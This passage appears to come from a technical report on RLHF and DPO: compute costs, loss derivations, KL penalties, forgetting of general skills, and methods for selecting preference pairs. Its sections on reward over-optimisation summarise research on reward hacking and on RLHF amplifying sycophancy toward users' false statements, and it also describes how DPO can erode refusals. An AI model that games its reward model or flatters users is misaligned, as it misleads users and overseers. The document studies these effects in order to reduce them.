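Some of the computing goes into finding good settings. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used about 11,849 GPU-hours for *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, training and testing DPO models under many combinations of learning rate and penalty strength. The worst combinations made a model perform worse than its SFT starting point. Good settings for one model size or dataset did not reliably work for another, so a developer can't safely tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one.

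Mahadik and colleagues also found that the ranking of settings after 20 to 30 per cent of training was a useful guide to the final ranking. A developer with nine candidates could therefore train each for a quarter of a full run and finish only the best, using as much computing as three full runs instead of nine.

Crashes and restarts add computing time and delays. The long stage of reinforcement learning in *CantoneseLLM v2* used another 775 GPU-hours on failed attempts. A full sweep of DPO learning rates for the 32B Olmo 3 Think model needed about 18 hours of running time, with 64 GPUs per job, but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

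### Data and labour

RLHF and DPO can use the same preference pairs, so collecting them takes the same labour for both. RLHF also trains a reward model on the pairs, which takes 128 GB of memory and 6N operations per token, about three quarters of the computing needed for one DPO pass over the same data. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without further human work.

When experts do the ranking, their time can cost far more than the computing. *AnesTRACE* (2026) reports that DPO on a 9-billion-parameter model took about 4 GPU-hours, or around $8 at the price above. Anaesthesiologists ranked the roughly 4,000 pairs used as data. If each pair took two minutes, which is a guess, the ranking would have taken about 133 hours of specialists' time.

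Many developers use a language model to rank answers. In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained on a public set of about 61,000 pairs that GPT-4 had ranked. The Olmo 3 team avoided ranking for many of its pairs by taking the chosen answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model.

Generating synthetic preference pairs also takes computing, which is left out of counts of DPO's training compute. Morrison and colleagues put the generation of Olmo 3's synthetic data at 4.9 million GPU-hours. That total covers data for SFT and DPO, as well as the filtering of prompts for reinforcement learning. The hours were measured on AMD chips and are not comparable with H100 hours.

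Checkable rewards need no preference pairs and take almost no computing to apply. In the first stage of reinforcement learning in *CantoneseLLM v2*, the reward calculations for 150 steps took 0.003 hours. The labour goes into preparing the problems. Ettinger and colleagues used language models to rewrite many of their programming problems and to write solutions and test cases for them, then ran the tests to remove faulty ones.

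### The price of a merge

Merging requires the resources used to train the models it combines. A developer who applies DPO and then averages the result with the starting model still needs the whole DPO run, including its data and tuning. Merging several trained models requires several training runs, though some may already have been done. For the 32B Olmo 3 model, the team merged two SFT runs with different learning rates, each of which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. Both came from a learning-rate search the team was running anyway.

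More elaborate merging methods need some of the resources that training does. *CoMerge* (2026) learns 1,445 separate coefficients for combining five 8-billion-parameter models. This took 38 GPU-minutes on one GPU, compared with 96 GPU-minutes on four GPUs for full DPO with the same preference data. Neither figure includes producing those data or testing the result, and the five models had to exist first. Lu and colleagues merge at every training step. The most direct way to do this would keep an extra copy of the pre-trained parameters in memory, so they altered the method to avoid it.

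When models are merged by simple average, testing takes the most resources. Each merge coefficient produces a new model, and the developer has to measure both its alignment and its retained skill. Testing nine coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9, three times each, on the 19,300-item suite of Thede and colleagues would require about 521,000 answers. At an average of 500 tokens each, generating them would take slightly more arithmetic than the 2.7-hour DPO run in the earlier example, and much more time, because the model writes them token by token. Tests with one-letter answers would need far less computing. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, testing one model took 36 to 44 hours on one GPU, longer than training it with DPO, so testing nine merges would take at least 324 GPU-hours.

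A developer can reduce this testing by trying a few widely spaced coefficients on a small set of questions, then running the full suite only on the best one or two. This is more reliable with large models, because Hu and colleagues found that accuracy changed smoothly with the coefficient in the larger models they merged, but less predictably in small ones. They also say that any merged model must have new safety tests before it is used, since merging mixes in parameters from a model that never had full safety training.

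## Running RLHF while keeping general skills

The basic RLHF loop generates answers, scores them and updates the model. It doesn't measure skills outside the training prompts, so a developer who wants to keep those skills has to add something to the process.

### Training the reward model

Developers often build the reward model from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual training method, which uses the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a person would prefer the chosen one:

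P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

The loss for one pair is −ln P, and training lowers the average loss over all pairs. If both answers have the same score, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence on training. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

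The InstructGPT team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter model, because training larger reward models was less stable. It kept all the comparisons for one prompt in the same batch, because the reward model overfitted after a single pass when comparisons from different prompts were shuffled together. In a separate test, reward models predicted about 72 per cent of the choices made by contractors whose other rankings were in the training data, and about 70 per cent of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

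### Sampling, scoring and updating

PPO compares each answer's score with the one its critic predicted. If an answer scores 1.5 and the critic expected 1.0, the answer has an advantage of 0.5, and PPO makes its tokens more likely. For each token, PPO maximises

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage and the ratio is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps the ratio within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage brings no further benefit once its probability passes 0.12.

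Clipping limits how far the model moves in one round of updates, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole run. PPO usually applies this penalty at every token and adds the reward model's score at the last one. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) explains that the expected token penalties add up to the divergence for the whole answer. For answers of 500 tokens, a divergence of 0.02 per token therefore equals 10 per answer, so developers need to know which unit a paper uses before copying its numbers.

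GRPO replaces the critic with a group average. If four answers to a prompt score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1. If all four have the same score, every advantage is zero and their scores don't change the model. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) omits this step because it introduces a bias related to question difficulty. The paper estimates the KL penalty at each token as q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, where p is the token's probability under the model and q its probability under the reference. This estimate is never negative, unlike ln(p/q).

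Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simpler relative of these methods, and Lin and colleagues used it for their main experiments. The model generates n answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The developer fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, as in SFT, then repeats the process with the updated model. The method uses no critic, and no answer has a negative advantage. Selecting the best of n answers produces a divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n from the model that generated them, which is 1.2 for 8 answers and 3.2 for 64. Repeated rounds move the model further from its starting point.

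### What the KL penalty does

RLHF with a KL penalty maximises

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the best possible solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table works through a prompt with three possible answers.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Best solution, β = 1 | Best solution, β = 0.2 |
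|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which give 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48 before rescaling. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and the KL divergence is 0.32. With β = 0.2, the multipliers are 1, 148 and about 22,000. The average reward reaches 1.99, and the divergence reaches 1.55. Lowering β from 1 to 0.2 raises the average reward by about as much as going from the original model to β = 1, but adds almost four times as much divergence.

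An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. In practice, training also misses answers that the model almost never writes, because they don't turn up in the samples. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that PPO makes this worse by keeping the model close to both its latest version and its starting point. As those two move apart, fewer good models lie near both. Their alternative splits the penalty between the two. On a helpfulness task, a language-model judge preferred answers from models trained this way to the starting model's answers 88 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for standard PPO. These win rates measure alignment. A weaker tie to the starting model might also reduce how much general skill the model keeps, which needs separate tests.

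### Why the penalty can miss lost skills

The KL penalty averages the divergence over the training prompts, so it doesn't reflect damage to French translation if none of the prompts involve it. Adding a few French translation prompts would not help much. If two of these have a divergence of 30 and the other 98 prompts have a divergence of 2, the average is only 2.56.

Training can also introduce a serious error while the divergence stays small. Suppose a model ends a 500-token solution with the right number half the time and a particular wrong number the other half. If training makes it choose that wrong number 99 per cent of the time and changes nothing else, the divergence is 0.64 for the whole answer, or about 0.0013 per token.

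The InstructGPT team tested whether a stronger penalty could restore lost skills. It raised the penalty coefficient β as high as 2.0 on its 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times the normal value, and used GPT-3 as the reference model. Scores on the reading tests SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

### Mixing in pre-training text

The team had more success with PPO-ptx, which adds ordinary pre-training to the reinforcement learning updates. Its objective is

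average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference) + γ × average log-probability of pre-training text

where γ sets the weight of the added text. The text covers many subjects and languages that are rare in the alignment prompts, so an update that damages the model's ability to predict it makes the objective worse. The table shows the change from GPT-3, in points, for the 175-billion-parameter model with worked examples in the prompt.

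| Test | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | −17.8 | +0.2 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | −7.5 | −1.9 |
| Questions in a conversation (QuAC) | −9.4 | +1.6 |
| French-to-English translation | −13.4 | −3.2 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | −3.2 | +2.9 |

These changes include the effect of SFT. Both versions of PPO started from a separate SFT model that also trained on some pre-training text during SFT, so the main SFT model's scores only approximate PPO's starting scores.

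The recovery was less complete without worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. PPO-ptx also lost some of PPO's gains in truthfulness. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, 75 per cent of the largest PPO model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 69 per cent for the largest PPO-ptx model. For the smallest models, the figures were 52 and 29 per cent. Contractors' overall preferences barely changed.

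The team used eight pre-training examples for every answer in the reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. With four, the model often got worse at predicting pre-training text during training. Lin and colleagues replayed pre-training text during rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using up to four times as much of it as alignment data. Simple weight averaging still did better on two of their three benchmarks, probably because the replayed text was only about 0.01 per cent of the pre-training data.

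Many developers do not have their starting model's pre-training data, but they can use that model to generate replacement text. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a post-training mixture of public data from the original model's training and new examples generated by that model. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) tested replay of self-generated text on a tiny model that learned four tasks in turn, including adding and sorting. Replay removed the forgetting entirely, but the experiment did not involve reinforcement learning.

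### Reward over-optimisation

A model can also get worse at the very thing the reward model is supposed to measure. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then ran PPO against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising during training, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. They found that the large model's score approximately followed

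score = d × (u − v × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and u and v depend on the reward model. The peak comes at d = exp(u/v − 1). With invented values of u = 1 and v = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is 20. By a divergence of 100 it has dropped to 0.79. A developer who watched only the training reward would see improvement all the way.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that, more data and larger reward models both improved the results. Training a larger language model did not bring the peak noticeably earlier. Like stopping training early, the KL penalty held the model at a smaller divergence but did not improve the large reward model's score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

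Stopping training at the right point is still useful. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared a penalised version of RLHF, which remained stable, with a version that had no reference model. Without a reference model, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at a divergence that did not cause immediate collapse in models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters. The safe amount of divergence may therefore differ between models.

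More preference data allow more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best achievable reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence or ln M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. If this holds, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the useful divergence by 25 per cent and the achievable reward by about 12 per cent. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, again with a large reward model in place of people. They optimised by picking the best of many answers or reweighting them, without training a model on the reward. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs much more divergence than best-of-n selection to get the same result, so ln M can't be used as a divergence limit for a PPO run.

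Over-optimisation often exaggerates a habit that the reward model slightly favours. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses what happens when a user states something false. If agreement is more common among the starting model's high-scoring answers than among the rest, stronger optimisation generally produces more agreement. In the three-answer example, if answer C were the one that agreed with the user, the best solution with β = 0.2 would raise agreement from 20 to 99 per cent. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists narrow and repetitive answers as another common result. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last.

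### Replaying earlier successes

Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget answers it found earlier in the same run. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to changes in the training material as the model changes. GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. A problem that the model has mastered therefore drops out of training, and the model may gradually forget how to solve it. If the model no longer samples any right answers, it can't relearn the solution from that problem.

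To test the effect of this changing material, Shen and colleagues saved the better-than-average answers from GRPO runs and used them for SFT on fresh copies of the starting model. They trained one copy on the answers in their original order and the other on the same answers shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings. In one test on mathematics, the model lost 7.9 points with the original order and 3.6 with the shuffled one.

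A developer can replay a model's old answers during training but cannot shuffle in answers it has not written yet. Shen and colleagues stored correct answers during GRPO and trained on a few of them at each step, giving this replay a weight of 0.1. They favoured problems the model seldom solved and made recently replayed problems less likely to be chosen again. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one try and at least once in 64 tries.

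| Task and model | One try, standard | One try, replay | 64 tries, standard | 64 tries, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 41.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 77.9 |
| Letter-for-digit puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 | 58.6 | 31.8 | 59.4 |

Replay improved the 64-try result in all eight settings tested and reduced losses in seven, but it usually slowed learning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it cut gains from 28.2 to 22.1 points and losses from 17.5 to 4.5. In a mathematics test with larger learning rates, standard GRPO collapsed, and a KL penalty did not reliably prevent this. Such a penalty is tied to the starting model, so it cannot protect a solution that the model learned later. The runs with replay remained stable.

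All these experiments used checkable rewards and tests that resembled the training tasks, so they do not show that replay would protect translation during RLHF on chat. Replay also needs a reliable way to choose which answers to save. If a developer saved the answers with the highest reward-model scores, some would have scored well only because of the reward model's mistakes, and replay would reinforce those mistakes. Saving answers that people had checked would be safer.

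Results with preference rewards are more mixed than the InstructGPT scores suggest. *Where and What to Reward?*, for example, reported gains in reasoning and coding. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT, and attributed this to on-policy data, not the KL penalty.

Sabbaghi and colleagues studied whether what a model learns in RLHF survives later training. They trained models for safety with GRPO and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models moved further from the versions before fine-tuning, although the scores of larger models fell less. The researchers then changed GRPO to give more weight to low-scoring answers, so that the reward stays high even if later training moves the model somewhat. When models were trained on mathematics and then on programming,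 those trained with the modified method kept 22 per cent higher accuracy on mathematics than those trained with standard GRPO.

### Settings and warning signs

The InstructGPT experiments are old, but they show how several settings affect general skill. The values below are better used as starting points for a hyperparameter search than copied directly.

| Setting | Value used or range tried | What the tests found |
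|---|---|---|
| Penalty strength, β | 0.02 | Human ratings were poor at 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Weight of pre-training text, γ | 27.8 | On the smallest model, values of 20 or more restored the reading scores, while higher values lowered the reward |
| Learning rate | Tried from about 0.0000026 to 0.000026 on the two smaller models | Without pre-training text, every run above about 0.000008 diverged |
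| Length of run | 256,000 answers | In runs twice as long, reading scores slipped from above GPT-3's level to slightly below it |

Newer work often uses smaller learning rates. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, penalised RLHF worked well at a rate of 0.000001, while Shen and colleagues' standard GRPO runs collapsed at 0.000003. A developer who sees sudden losses should probably try a lower rate before a stronger penalty.

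Rising reward is weak evidence that a run is going well. People or a judge that played no part in training should regularly compare the model's answers with those of the starting model. If the reward keeps rising but the model stops improving in these comparisons, it is probably over-optimising the reward, and an earlier checkpoint may be better.

The developer also needs to run skill tests during training, because people may like a model's answers more even as its other skills decline. Measuring the loss on a fixed sample of pre-training text takes little compute, so the developer can run this extra check more often. The developer learns more from the KL divergence by measuring it separately for chat, code, mathematics and other languages, and by including kinds of prompt that are not in the training data. Sabbaghi and colleagues saw helpfulness nearly collapse at a divergence of about 0.3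 per token. That figure comes from fine-tuning after RLHF, so lower values are not necessarily safe.

With GRPO, the developer should also track the share of prompts whose answers still get different scores. In the letter-for-digit puzzles, that share fell rapidly to zero as standard training stalled. A reward model seldom gives two answers the same score, so in RLHF the developer should instead watch for a shrinking spread of scores among the answers to each prompt. A smaller spread can mean that most answers are now good, but if the model also solves fewer test problems in 64 tries than before, it is losing solutions.

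## Running DPO while keeping general skills

DPO trains on the same preference pairs as a reward model, with almost the same loss function, but computes the scores from the language model's own probabilities. A standard run doesn't sample answers from the model during training, so keeping general skills depends on the choice of pairs, the settings and separate tests.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the best solution to RLHF's KL-penalised objective. If Z is the total of the reweighted probabilities before rescaling, that solution is

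best(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

r(y) = β × ln( best(y) / ref(y) ) + β × ln Z

In the earlier three-answer example with β = 1, Z was 2.79 and the probability of answer C rose from 0.20 to 0.53. The formula gives ln(0.53/0.20) + ln 2.79 = 0.97 + 1.03 = 2, which is C's reward.

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair share a prompt and therefore a Z, so the term β × ln Z cancels. DPO then puts the model in training in place of the best solution and minimises −ln P, just as reward-model training does:

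loss = −ln σ( β × (L_chosen − L_rejected) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and L is an answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the reference. The margin is the difference between the two answers' log-ratios.

### What each update does

A training step on one pair changes the parameters in proportion to

β × weight × ( ∇ ln p(chosen) − ∇ ln p(rejected) )

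where ∇ stands for the direction that raises a quantity fastest and the weight is σ(−β × margin). The step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down. At the start both log-ratios are zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The weight shrinks as the model learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without it could make the model degenerate.

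Suppose β = 0.1 and training has brought the chosen answer's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected answer's to −8. The margin is 10, the loss is 0.31 and the weight is 0.27. The chosen answer is now about 7 times as likely as under the reference model, as the developer wanted. If the log-ratios are instead −5 and −15, the margin, loss and weight are the same, but the chosen answer is about 148 times less likely than under the reference model.

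### Likelihood displacement

DPO can lower its loss while making the chosen answers less likely on average than they were before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Some other answers must then become more likely, which is harmless if they are as good as the chosen ones.

DPO can make the preferred answer much less likely, as one experiment showed by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and versions of Yes were among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as a lower-case yes.

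DPO can raise the probability of a word that was neither chosen nor rejected, because of how a model scores words. The model multiplies a vector for the current text by a vector for each possible next word, and a DPO step moves the text vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose No is chosen and Never is rejected, and the vectors are (−3, 1) for No, (−4, 0) for Never and (3, 1) for Yes, where the first number tracks roughly how affirmative a word is. No minus Never is (1, 1), which points partly towards agreement because No is less emphatic than Never. Moving the text vector by half of this difference changes the scores of No, Never and Yes by −1, −2 and +2. If their probabilities were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, they become 0.47, 0.01 and 0.52. The margin between No and Never has grown by 1, as DPO is meant to do, but Yes is now the most likely answer.

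For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES from the model's internal vectors for the two answers. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

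Displacement can also weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set and trained models to prefer refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and some of the probability shifted to harmful answers.

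DPO may harm mathematics and reasoning in the same way. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to reduce these skills, and notes that only a few answers to such questions are correct. If DPO moves probability away from a correct solution, that probability is therefore likely to go to a wrong one. In open conversation, many other answers may be just as good, and Razin and colleagues think displacement there is often benign.

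### Remedies and their limits

A common remedy adds SFT on the chosen answers:

loss = DPO loss − λ × average log-probability of the chosen answer's tokens

The extra SFT term makes the loss rise when the chosen answer becomes less likely. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in the refusal rate. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15 per cent of pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept.

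Keeping the chosen answers probable does not necessarily protect other skills. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times with λ = 0.5, on pairs that mostly favoured long analyses of company filings. The probability of the chosen answers stayed almost unchanged, and at least 96 per cent of the growth in the margin came from making the rejected answers less probable. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points on extracting facts from filings, 3.5 points on calling software tools, and 30 points (from 93.8 to 63.6 per cent) on sorting questions under one of five short labels.

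The preference pairs left out extraction as well as sorting, so missing coverage alone can't explain the loss. Yuan suspects that the short labels were furthest in style from the long answers the pairs rewarded, but three tasks are too few to test this. The experiment also can't show how much the SFT term helped, because it had no run without that term.

Other remedies change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the divergence used to derive DPO's loss. The resulting method, SquaredPO, reduced displacement in experiments and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. The paper proves that a divergence must meet a certain condition to prevent displacement, but not that meeting it is enough.

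### Why β only partly restrains drift

β determines how large the margin becomes before updates fade. The weight falls to 0.27 when the margin reaches 1/β, which is 2 for β = 0.5, 10 for β = 0.1 and 100 for β = 0.01. A larger β therefore slows training on each pair sooner and tends to keep the model closer to the reference.

This restraint applies only to the answers in the data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as entering implicitly, through the reference model. The loss for each pair depends only on the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. It stays at 0.31 even if the probability lost by the chosen answer goes to an answer that the reference model almost never gave. In RLHF, the penalty would rise once the model began to sample that answer. Both methods can miss damage outside the training prompts, but DPO can also miss damage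 on the training prompts.

### Sampling fresh pairs

In online DPO, the model writes new answers during training, people or a judge rank them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. Iterative DPO does the same in rounds. If a bad answer has become more likely, it will probably appear in the next samples. If it then loses a comparison, training can make it less likely.

Sampling from the model only once does not provide this correction. Razin and colleagues sampled the refusal pairs from the same model they then trained, and its refusal rate still collapsed. A second round would probably have sampled some of the new harmful answers and marked them as worse. The two answers in a fresh pair can also be too alike, because a model often gives the same kind of answer twice. The developer should therefore generate several answers per prompt and pick two that clearly differ.

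Generating and ranking answers removes much of DPO's cost advantage over RLHF. The developer must also decide whether to keep the original reference model. If they replace it with the latest model after each round, β limits the drift within each round but not the total drift across rounds.

When a developer uses a public dataset, the answers come from other models, and the starting model may assign them very low probability. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first applying SFT to the chosen answers and using the resulting model as the reference.

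### Choosing pairs that cause less forgetting

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) examines which preference pairs harm general skills most. Its method, BALIGN, scores every pair on three warning signs before training and keeps those with the lowest combined scores.

One sign is a large margin between the two answers' probabilities under the starting model, which BALIGN measures as the difference in their average log-probability per token. If the model already strongly favours the chosen answer, training on the pair teaches it little but still changes its parameters. If it strongly favours the rejected answer, reversing that preference requires a large change to the parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, BALIGN gives a margin in favour of the chosen answer three times the weight of an equal margin in favour of the rejected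 one.

Unequal answer lengths matter because DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer. Suppose the log-ratio of every token in both answers rises by 0.02. The total rises by 4 for a chosen answer of 200 tokens and by 2 for a rejected answer of 100 tokens. The margin grows by 2, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

BALIGN also measures how much the wording of a preference pair overlaps with text from tests of general skills, giving more weight to distinctive words. Kim and colleagues expected updates from pairs with similar wording to interfere with the parameters that support those skills.

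To test each sign separately, they sorted a public set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness into five equal buckets, from lowest to highest risk, and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each bucket. Forgetting is the fall in average score across tests of knowledge, instruction following, science questions, programming and school mathematics. Alignment gain is the rise in the share of unseen pairs where the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Each cell shows forgetting, then alignment gain, in points.

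| Bucket | Probability margin | Length difference | Text overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| 2 | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| 3 | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| 4 | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

The probability margin predicted forgetting best. The fifth of the data with the largest margins caused over four times as much forgetting as any other fifth and produced about half the gain. Forgetting also tended to rise with the difference in length. Text overlap did not predict forgetting, contrary to the interference argument, but the model learned less about people's preferences from pairs with high overlap.

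In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues compared BALIGN with full-data training, a random sample and nine other selection methods. Every selection method kept 5 per cent of the pairs. The table includes Selective DPO, which keeps pairs that are easy for separately trained DPO models, and OGS, which keeps pairs whose updates conflict least with general skills. Each cell again lists forgetting first, then gain.

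| Training data | Llama, helpfulness | Qwen, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| Selective DPO | 5.18 / 5.64 | 2.19 / 3.37 | 5.41 / 10.53 | 3.42 / 8.91 |
| OGS | 1.07 / 2.09 | 0.83 / −0.26 | 1.62 / 6.17 | 2.03 / 3.94 |
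| BALIGN | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

BALIGN led to the least forgetting in all four settings, and its gain was always the highest or second highest. When Llama was trained on all the helpfulness pairs, it lost about 10 points on instruction following and 9 on mathematics, but under 3 on knowledge. With BALIGN, it lost 2 points on instruction following and none on mathematics.

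Much of the improvement came from training less. With three passes and batches of 128 pairs, training on all the helpfulness data takes about 1,030 updates, while training on 5 per cent of it takes about 51. For Llama, a random 5 per cent reduced forgetting nearly three quarters as much as BALIGN did. The remaining difference of 1.2 points could easily be noise, since 1.1 of those points come from nine extra problems solved on the 164-problem programming test. The alignment results are stronger evidence for careful selection. In the harmlessness tests, BALIGN retained only slightly more skill than a random sample, but its alignment gain was 3.8 points higher for Llama and 4.9 points higher for Qwen.

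The alignment measure is also narrow because it compares only the probabilities of two supplied answers. A model affected by displacement could score well on it while writing answers worse than either, so developers using BALIGN should also have people or a judge compare answers the model writes itself.

BALIGN favours pairs with a small probability margin, which measures how much more likely the starting model is to produce the better answer than the worse one. This is compatible with advice to use clearly different answers, if the difference is in quality. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that DPO aligned a model better on pairs with a large gap in quality ratings than on pairs with a small one. The best pairs may therefore have a clear difference in quality that the starting model's probabilities do not yet reflect. Pang and colleagues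 also found that pairs with similar ratings improved alignment when they used them for SFT instead of discarding them.

Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, found that the preferred answer was the wrong one in 71 per cent of their pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before training, they propose dividing the total improvement in pairs whose chosen answer scores better by the total worsening in pairs whose chosen answer scores worse. A ratio below 1 predicts that DPO will make the measured property worse. If answers count only as right or wrong, the GSM8K ratio can be at most 29/71, or 0.41. Their method then gives less weight to the pairs that would do harm, so that the average weight of those pairs equals the ratio.

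### Training on SFT and preference data together

Training on SFT and preference data in separate stages can also cause forgetting. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that a model gradually loses what it learned in the first stage during the second, and that a KL penalty can't prevent this when the two stages use different data. Their alternative, ALRIGHT, chooses at random before each update whether to train on SFT or preference data. A variant, MAXRIGHT, picks whichever objective is further from its best achievable value.

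For some datasets, running DPO and then SFT provably never reaches the best trade-off between the two objectives, however long training lasts, while alternating between DPO and SFT does approach it. A developer would run DPO before SFT when teaching new skills to an aligned model. The proof doesn't cover the more usual order, in which SFT comes first.

In tests on Llama-3-8B with three balances of SFT and DPO, training on both together improved alignment much more than general knowledge, compared with training in separate stages. Separate stages gave an average of 72.9 per cent on a broad knowledge test, while three joint methods averaged 73.0 to 74.3 per cent. A language-model judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers 61 per cent of the time after separate stages and 85 to 87 per cent of the time after joint training.

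Computing both the DPO and SFT losses at every step increased running time by up to 58 per cent, while alternating between them added little. Alternating also lets the developer include SFT data on mathematics, code or translation, which an SFT term on the chosen answers would not cover.

### Settings and signs of trouble

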